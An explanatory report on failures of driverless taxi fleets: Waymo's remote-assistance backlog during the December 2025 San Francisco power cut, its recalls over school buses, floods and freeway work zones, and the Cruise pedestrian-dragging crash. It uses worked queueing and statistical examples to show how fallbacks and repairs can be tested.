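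The cars coped for about five hours before the surge in requests, so their driving was not the main weakness. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The safety engineer Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo did not suspend its service until almost an hour after the surge began. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo staff told a city hearing in March that PG&E had been too optimistic about when the power would return, and that Waymo had wanted riders to reach their destinations.

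Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A dispatcher calling about the fire was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless car companies to avoid the area. The mayor eventually texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

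### What the 1,593 stops mean

Waymo argues that the number of stops does not measure the fleet's effect on traffic, because some cars stopped for congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead, and some that sent requests for help may not have needed it. The company knew of only two cars that first responders had moved.

The city counted at least four. It also identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars, and in seven a stuck Waymo blocked a bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these figures are far too low because its staff were too busy to write reports.

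Both sides may be right, because the 1,593 stops probably include many that did no harm, while the 42 incidents include only those that somebody reported with a location. Neither figure shows how long the stops lasted. If they averaged two minutes, cars stood still for a total of 53 hours, and if they averaged ten minutes, the total was 266 hours. The 96% figure doesn't help, because a car that drove on after 40 minutes counts the same as one that drove on after two. In January, Waymo's lawyer claimed that the number of stops was a trade secret because it would reveal how heavily the company uses its fleet. Waymo published the number three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

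Crash statistics would leave out most of this harm because they don't count delays to ambulances. The usual definition of a safe stop, called a "minimal risk condition", may not account for it either. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to this concept. He thinks a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

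### How the queue grew

A queue forms whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose that remote assistants can answer 100 requests a minute, and a large fleet starts to send 150:

backlog = (150 − 100) × minutes elapsed

wait for a new request = backlog / 100

Waymo has not published its own figures, so the ones here are invented. After half an hour, 1,500 cars are waiting for an answer, and a new request takes 15 minutes to get one.

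The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 80 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 75 minutes to clear. This could help explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Cars that were finishing trips or returning to a depot still had to cross dark junctions, and some would still have requested help.

In a smaller fleet the queue eventually levels off, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. For example, 1,000 cars that each need help once in every 20 minutes of driving send about 50 requests a minute. If the assistants can answer 60 a minute, hardly any cars wait. If the power cut then spreads and each car needs help twice as often, the queue grows until 400 cars are stopped, each waiting nearly seven minutes. It stops growing there because the 600 cars still driving send exactly the 60 requests a minute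 that the assistants can answer.

The real queue may have been worse than this. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some Waymos were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free one car before they could free the one behind it. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, a car blocking ten others may wait behind cars blocking none. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

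Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and working only on San Francisco, there would have been about 12 cars in the affected area for each assistant.

### Why averages hide the problem

Cars in a fleet share a remote assistance team, and a power cut can make many of them need help at once. A team sized on the assumption that cars need help independently may therefore be too small. For example, if each of 829 cars independently needed help 2% of the time, about 17 would need it at once on average, and the chance of more than 40 needing it at any given moment would be less than one in a million. A team of 40 would look more than adequate under that assumption.

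Figures averaged over months would not reveal this. If the fleet in the first queue example normally sends 5 requests a minute, but sends 150 a minute for one hour in a 90-day quarter, the quarterly average rises from 5 to 5.07. That is still only about 5% of what the assistants can handle.

The average success rate is just as misleading. The fallback counts as working here if a car gets an answer within two minutes. In the bad hour, only requests from the first four minutes meet that standard, so q, the probability that the fallback works, is about 7%, compared with 98.7% over the whole quarter. Using 98.7% in the formula for unhandled encounters would give the right total for the quarter, but it wouldn't show that nearly all the failures came within one hour, when ambulances also needed the roads.

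A more useful measure would be the largest number of cars that might need help in the same few minutes, and how often that could happen. As with the hospitals in the pandemic, records from more cars do little to improve estimates of that frequency.

The power cut also weakened Waymo's other fallbacks. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on the first responder hotline. The city relied on the hotline when cars got stuck, so the delays came when it most needed answers. Waymo's own facilities had also lost power, which made them harder to use as a refuge for the cars.

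### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The event was not new for a single car, although Waymo's lawyer called it "novel" at a hearing in January (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). Waymo had listed dark traffic lights as a condition and planned a response, and the lawyer said that asking for confirmation had worked in earlier, smaller power cuts.

Waymo had adopted the practice early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. If cars are spread evenly over a city, the number caught in a power cut is about the size of the fleet multiplied by the share of the city that loses power. With 100 cars and a cut that covers 3% of the city, about three cars are affected. If the fleet grows tenfold to 1,000 cars and the cut covers ten times as much of the city, or 30%, about 300 cars are affected, a hundred times as many.

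Success in small power cuts is weak evidence about large ones, because the backlog of requests grows without limit only when they arrive faster than assistants can answer them. If assistants can answer 100 requests a minute, cars get quick answers at 60 or 80 requests a minute and probably at 95, but at 105 the backlog keeps growing. Waiting times would have given little warning below 100 requests a minute. The share of time that assistants were busy would have been a better warning, since it rises steadily from 60% to 80% to 95% at those rates. Jones and colleagues similarly measured how close each query to a language model came to causing a failure.

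Others had seen the risk. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended planning for emergencies, including how well transport systems would keep working. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for plans that allowed for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo.

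The power cut therefore seems to have been an extreme case of a listed condition, not an unanticipated one. A company can study such cases in advance by looking up how often large power cuts have occurred and calculating how many of its cars one would affect. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, but SFMTA fairly argues that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, whether companies call them "edge cases" or "novel challenges".

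### Testing remote assistance in advance

A rough calculation would have exposed the problem without a test on real cars. If all 829 cars requested help at the same moment, 70 assistants were free and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about six minutes. To answer every car within two minutes, Waymo would need about 207 assistants. The 30 seconds is a guess, and in practice some of the 70 would be off duty or helping cars in other cities.

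A load test would replace the guess with a measurement. The company could send recorded requests to real assistants at a steadily increasing rate until waiting times passed a set limit. It should run the test with the smallest shift of the week and include hotline calls, because requests and calls surged together in December. The test also needs to cover what the cars do while they wait, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction can't wait ten minutes with as little harm as one that has pulled over.

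Losing the mobile network is a harsher test, because no car can then reach an assistant, however many are on duty. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Many people there reported losing mobile service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and it isn't clear how much the lost signal contributed. Some cars stood idle so long that they had to be towed. Koopman pointed out that a car without communications cannot get help, and that Waymo has too few assistants to free 100 cars at once in any case.

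Engineers could test this by switching off the data connection of a few cars on closed streets, first while the cars are driving normally and then while they are waiting for an answer. The test should mainly show whether a car can get out of the way on its own. A second mobile network is a useful backup, but one power failure could disable both networks, so a test should also cut both.

San Francisco wants companies to practise with the city as well. SFMTA asked the CPUC to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, update them as their fleets or service areas grew, and test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage an emergency talk through an invented one step by step. It costs little and is good at revealing confusion about who calls whom. For example, a planner might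 ask who answers the fire department when every assistant is busy. The city's 31 calls were spread over five hours, so a few people assigned only to its dispatchers could probably have answered nearly all of them immediately.

The city also needs exercises on the road, because talking through a scenario can't show how long a queue will get or whether a car will clear a junction. It could close some streets at night and switch off their traffic lights. An exercise with 24 cars would not overload 70 assistants, but the company could limit the exercise to two assistants to match December's ratio of 12 cars to one. A small exercise would still miss some effects of scale, such as gridlock across many streets.

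Firefighters and police have moved many stalled cars using the steering wheel and pedals. SFMTA warned in separate comments that cars without these controls would need towing, which could make a mass stoppage or an earthquake much harder to manage. An exercise with today's cars would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a city could clear a future fleet without them.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it could respond sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling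 the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

Removing the requests deals with the cause of the queue, which is more reliable than hiring enough people for the worst night, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. Little is lost if the check rarely changed what a car did, but Waymo has not published how often assistants told a car to wait. Human confirmation can also be wrong. A remote agent later gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

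The change has two other limits. Waymo has to tell the cars that there is a power cut, so if the mobile networks fail before the message arrives, the cars may go back to asking for confirmation when nobody can reply. The change also applies only to dark traffic lights, and the cars in the Presidio were stuck in congestion. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November 2026, after which Waymo paused its service in the city. Anything that affects many cars at once can overload the assistants, and Waymo would need a separate fix for each cause it thought of. More assistants, or cars that can clear the road unaided, would help with all of them.

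Waymo also seems more willing to pause service early. Days after the flooding, it announced with the mayor that it would pause its Bay Area service before another storm arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Parked cars send no requests, so this is probably the company's most dependable fallback. But it leaves riders without service, and it depends on a forecast, which nobody will have for an earthquake or a substation fire.

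### California's rules since April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) summarises them. Several of the rules address the kinds of failure seen in December, though an earlier state law had already called for some of these.

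Since 1 July, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies to certify that they answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the situation of the car involved. When officials declare an area off limits, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Companies must monitor their link to each driverless car using a backup network, and explain what the car will do if the link fails. The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours without suspending its whole permit.

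The 30-second limit would have greatly helped the dispatchers, whose calls in December lasted five minutes on average, but it covers calls from officials, not requests from the cars. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car that is waiting for remote assistance or stuck behind another car may receive that instruction in time and still be unable to leave.

A company applying for a permit must describe its safety case, the structured argument for safety, which covers remote assistance. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires this description to include what triggers a request for help, how long responses take and how the company tests its plans for incidents, for instance with simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. The DMV could therefore ask about surges in requests. But a company could report an average response time, which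 would have looked fine before the December power cut. The DMV would learn more by asking how long responses take when a third of a city's cars request help within the same ten minutes.

Requiring companies to describe their own tests is also a weaker measure than the joint exercises San Francisco requested. The city had urged the CPUC to take up disaster planning early, but the first proposed decision, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026), dealt with matters such as permit exemptions, airports and how companies report changes to their design envelopes. Local agencies have started some of the work themselves. SFCTA and a neighbouring county's transport authority plan to use a federal grant to develop emergency procedures for driverless fleets, and the city's supervisors have asked Waymo to take part.

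## Whether Waymo's recalls fixed what they were meant to fix

Waymo's recalls provide a useful record of whether repairs worked after a failure, because US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect, its history and its remedy to the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo owns all its cars, so it carries out recalls itself, by updating the software or setting new limits on where and when the cars drive. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it recalled its cars over stopped school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones. In all three cases, similar failures happened again after the first remedy.

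### School buses

Texas and other states require drivers to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation in October. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

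Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and a car that had stopped for a school bus could now wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the fleet's record with earlier versions showed no sign of the fault.

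Waymo decided on 30 October to release an urgent update and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall report, filed on 10 December, links the fault to 12 citations but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

Austin's school district was not convinced that Waymo's updates had fixed the problem. Its lawyers' letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that updates were in place. Many cars did not receive the update until later that month, so those five are weaker evidence against the repair than they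 seem. Press accounts have overstated the case against the repair. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 violations after the update, which the letter contradicts.

### The remote agent's wrong answer

Better evidence comes from an incident in Austin just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, when every car had had the update for eight weeks. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

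Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Nobody was hurt.

In Austin, the car stopped and stayed stopped, as the recall intended, but the violation followed when a remote agent, the car's fallback, gave a wrong answer. Remote assistance failed during the San Francisco power cut because answers came too late. Software updates to the car would not have corrected the agent's mistake in Austin, so anyone checking only the driving software would have counted that encounter as a success.

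Even a low human error rate could matter. If cars asked agents about 1 in 20 stopped school buses, and agents wrongly answered "No" to 1 in 100 of those questions, the wrong answers would cause one violation in every 2,000 encounters, however well the software drove. Waymo could measure the error rate by mixing recordings of buses with active signals into agents' ordinary work. By the rule of three, 300 recordings without a wrong answer would put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Waymo could also require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a loading school bus, because a wrong "No" can endanger a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait briefly.

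The NTSB also lists a violation two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined the cause of either violation.

### How many clean encounters a repair needs

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The query is not a finding that the repair failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

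Even if most of the incidents came after the repair, the rate may have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then includes about 36 school weeks. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. The fleet's mileage also roughly doubled, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

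A proper comparison needs the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested that figure for every car in December 2025, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Suppose the answer had shown that the old software committed a violation in 1 of every 500 encounters. After the update, the cars then pass 500 buses without a violation. If the repair had achieved nothing, the chance of such a record would still be

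(1 − 1/500)^500 ≈ 37%

To bring that chance below 5% takes about 1,500 clean encounters. Passing this test rules out a useless repair, but not a poor one.

| Effect of the repair | Chance of 500 clean encounters | Chance of 1,500 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None (still 1 in 500) | 37% | 5% |
| Halves the violations | 61% | 22% |
| Removes 90% of them | 90% | 74% |

*An invented example, assuming that encounters are independent.*

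A repair that removed 90% of the violations would still have a one-in-four chance of failing the longer test, so a single violation does not prove that nothing has improved. Engineers should find out what caused it and compare the violation rates before and after the repair.

The old software would have averaged three violations in the 1,500 encounters. A company that knows only how often violations used to occur can therefore run the same test by counting days instead of encounters. Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days, or about three every 13 days, so the minimum evidence of improvement would have been about 13 days of ordinary school traffic without a citation.

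Waymo reports that it has had no citations since March. By early November, that was roughly 20 school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced about 33 citations. If police and school districts were still looking as hard as before, the cars have almost certainly improved, and the rate is probably below a tenth of what it was. But the citations stopped months after the previous November's update, so the update alone can hardly explain the change. Something else seems to have changed by the spring, perhaps the software or the instructions to remote agents.

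Citations also miss some violations. The first event Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA's confidential count would be a better measure if divided by the number of encounters.

### Floods

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car into a creek because it had responded wrongly to a hazard its monitor had detected.

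A rule to stop for deep water would require the software to tell deep water from a harmless sheet of rain on the road, because a car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road would create a different danger. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the remedy was missing and required an amended report.

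Meanwhile, Waymo narrowed the design envelope. On the day of the accident, it used weather-related controls on the service and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The software still responded to water in the same way.

The restriction failed within a month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reported that an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. One passenger told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that her taxi first got stuck in a flooded church parking lot while trying to pull over for safety. The place the car chose for its safe stop was therefore flooded too. Waymo said it had to recover only one car and that "a handful" of others were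 held up, according to a later AJC (2026) article.

Waymo said the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert. It also said these alerts were only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs did not keep the cars off the flooded roads either.

### Recognising the boundary in time

Excluding flooded roads from the operating envelope only helps if the car or its operator can tell that a flood is near, and early enough to act. If moving cars off low-lying roads takes 20 minutes, an alert 10 minutes before the water arrives is too late. Suppose a fleet would meet ten dangerous floods a year, and eight of them come with enough warning. The restriction can keep the cars out of at most eight. In the other two, the cars will respond to the water as badly as before, because the restriction doesn't change how they respond.

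Weather forecasts also can't predict floods that weather doesn't cause, such as those from a burst water main. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer.

The boundary is much easier to enforce when it depends on something the car can always determine, such as its location or the time. An operator can remove a frequently flooded road from the map, so that its cars avoid the road in any weather. In November 2025, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until its cars obeyed the law. The cars could follow this schedule without predicting where every school bus would stop.

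Limits like these rule out a lot of safe driving along with the dangerous driving. Austin's proposal would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. According to CBT News, the district said that Waymo refused to stop operating near schools, and Waymo did not explain why. Waymo could argue that some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses. That argument depends on Waymo's claim that it is better than humans around buses, which was disputed.

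A pause can also last too long to be practical. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticised Waymo's cars for blocking traffic during the power cut, called a short pause for floods "the responsible and right thing to do". But he added that a taxi service must eventually cope with bad weather, because the rest of the world has to.

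### Freeway work zones

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better information about closures would do little to stop a car that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard.

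Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall in June. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. Cars started to return to freeways on 25 June, only nine days after the first installation. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported.

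The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Three more followed on 9 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

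Starting 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesman said the repeated entries posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The first concerned closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy, so the interim remedy was again to stay off freeways. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had finished the software update for the second recall on 6 November, before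 filing it.

The June filing describes 13 entries into work zones in 38 days, from 11 April to 18 May. The November recall describes 11 incidents in 40 days. These similar counts make it unlikely that the June update solved the problem, but it may still have helped. Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, and the two filings may define an incident differently.

A period without incidents can be misleading. The first incident on the November list came about 14 weeks after cars returned to freeways. If none occurred before then, a review at the end of September would have found no incidents since the return, but possibly only because freeway service was returning gradually and the cars had met few work zones.

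Counting each car separately would also exaggerate the evidence, because 15 of the 24 known entries happened on three days, probably when several cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. If the old software failed at 1 in 50 closures, a convincing check of the fix would need about 150 different closures without a failure, with varied layouts of cones, signs and lighting.

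### Vehicle counts

News reports give various figures for the number of cars involved, partly because each filing counted a different group at a different time.

| Subject | Filed or opened | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| School buses (recall) | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Flooded roads (recall) | May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Freeway work zones (recall) | June 2026 | 3,871 |
| School buses (recall query) | 6 November 2026 | 2,895 |
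| Closed lanes and manual traffic control (two recalls) | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 each |

*The first three figures come from Waymo's filings, the fourth from Claims Journal and the last from Rivers.*

At least one press report said the November recalls covered 3,871 cars, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That is the June figure, which includes only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November recalls also include the sixth generation.

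A recall covers every car with the affected system, so none of these numbers measures how often the cars misbehaved. The June filing covers 3,871 vehicles but describes only 13 entries into work zones.

### Evidence before release

Four days after the Austin district's letter, NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed Waymo about both remedies, which need different kinds of evidence (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). She asked whether the company had stopped driving at the requested times and whether it had a suitable software fix.

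For a software change, engineers can first replay the recorded failures and check that the new version handles them. This shows that a known fault is gone, but not how often other faults will cause the same failure. They should also replay a large random sample of encounters that went well, because the August 2025 release introduced a new fault. A replay of the driving software would still have missed the January error unless it also tested the agents.

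Waymo reported "successful validation" of the school bus update but did not describe the validation in the recall filing. Six days passed between the decision to release the update and the first installations. At the old rate, the fleet would have averaged about 1.4 citations in that time, so six days on the road without a citation would have been weak evidence that the update worked. Replays could have provided far more encounters.

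Waiting for better evidence would have kept the old software on the road, and two more weeks of it would have meant about three more citations. It was therefore reasonable for Waymo to release the update quickly, provided that it treated the update as unproven until enough encounters had occurred. Claiming within three weeks that the new software was better than human drivers was harder to justify.

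To test a narrower envelope, engineers can take past floods and count how many times the alerts and sensor readings available at the time would have triggered the restriction early enough. If they would have done so in all of 60 varied floods, the share of floods that arrive without enough warning is probably below 5%. Engineers should also measure how long the fleet takes to leave an area, and test what happens to a car that is already inside when the restriction begins.

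A ban on freeways needs much less evidence, because a car can identify freeways from its map. Engineers mainly have to check that the map is right and that the replacement routes are safe. Deciding when to lift the ban is harder, because the cars then depend on the repaired software. In the summer, Waymo was right to restrict the cars before repairing the software, but the autumn incidents suggest that it lifted the restriction too early.

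### Waymo's safety record and the regulators' concerns

Waymo cited its overall record when it announced the school bus recall, saying its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It reports no collisions from the school bus fault and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It has also argued that the recall process does not suit continuously improved software. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

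A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still handle one rare condition badly. Two dozen entries into work zones would hardly change a crash rate calculated over tens of millions of miles. The lack of collisions in those entries is also weak evidence of safety, because if 1 in 20 led to a collision, there would still be a 29% chance of none in 24. The DMV did not need to wait for an injury before judging the risk to road workers unacceptable.

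The DMV's ban will stay in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. This may be difficult, because the ban covers testing on the state's freeways as well as carrying passengers there. People could drive the cars past work zones while the software plans a route without controlling the car. That would show whether the software would have entered a closed lane, but not whether it could get out safely. To test that, Waymo would have to put a car inside a closed lane on a test track or in simulation.

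## Testing safe stops and fallback controllers by injecting faults

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was one of the car's planned responses to a collision, so the fallback added to the harm. Engineers can look for such failures in advance with fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault, in simulation or on a real system, to see how the system responds.

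### The right response to the wrong collision

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software that detected collisions also decided whether the car should pull over or stay where it was. It chose between these fallbacks based on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the impact seemed. On 2 October, the software diagnosed a side impact and ordered a car to pull over when it should have stayed still.

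Cruise commissioned two investigations, one by a law firm and a technical one by the engineering company Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman, in view of the taxi's camera |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software correctly identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
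| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect, with the car already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

*Times from Koopman.*

Just before contact, the woman was too close to the car for its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect most of her. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes Exponent's finding that only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the fallback ran as designed for a side impact that had not happened. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move, but Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

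The car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because the woman's legs made a wheel slip, which the software misdiagnosed as a faulty wheel-speed sensor. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified them.

In the formula for unhandled encounters, p is the probability that the monitor notices a problem and q is the probability that the fallback then works. A test could have given Cruise good marks for both, because the car did notice a collision and could pull over reliably. The mistake came in between, when the software chose a fallback. With more than one fallback, the formula needs another factor, r, for the probability of choosing the right one:

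unhandled rate = encounter rate × (1 − p × r × q)

With the earlier figures of p = 0.90 and q = 0.95, 14.5% of encounters go unhandled if the choice is always correct (r = 1). If r is 0.90, the share rises to 23%.

### Which test would have exposed it

Ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem in time. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to the software engineer Luu's notes on the law firm's report, this was the fleet's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. At Cruise's estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles would have been between 5% and 39%.

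Engineers were also unlikely to design a test around the exact accident. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through this collision. But engineers could have run a test without the other car by putting a dummy low against the front bumper, deleting it from the software's list of tracked objects at the moment of contact, and checking whether the car moved again after stopping.

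An even simpler test would have been to simulate a frontal collision, change the diagnosis from "front" to "side", and check whether anything else kept the car still. On 2 October, nothing else kept the car still until the wheel slipped.

Cruise already had simulation tools. According to Luu's notes, the next morning its chief executive suggested using them to see what a Cruise car would have done in the other driver's position. That might have helped Cruise defend its record, but it would not have tested the fallback. Cruise later spent about three weeks simulating comparable collisions and searching its past driving data. It then changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this accident.

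Koopman recommends a more general safeguard. A car that has hit something should know where every nearby pedestrian is, including any who may be under it, before it moves. If it is unsure, it should wait briefly for remote assistance. Waiting has a cost, since a stopped car blocks traffic, and Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly. The car should pull over only if

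probability that someone is underneath × harm of dragging them < harm of blocking the road

If dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait whenever the probability that moving would drag someone is above 1 in 100,000. When the car has just lost track of a pedestrian in front of it, the probability is far higher than that.

### How to inject a fault

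A fault-injection test starts with a precise description of the fault. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, specify its type, the condition that triggers it, its duration, its severity and the hazard they expect it to cause. For the Cruise collision, the description might be:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | The software loses track of a pedestrian |
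| Trigger | 0.3 seconds before contact |
| Duration | 10 seconds |
| Severity | Lidar only, or lidar and cameras |
| Expected hazard | The car moves with a person underneath |

The trigger, which determines when a fault occurs, can matter as much as the fault itself. A car that loses track of a pedestrian five seconds before contact may have time to detect her again, so engineers should repeat the test, injecting the fault at different moments.

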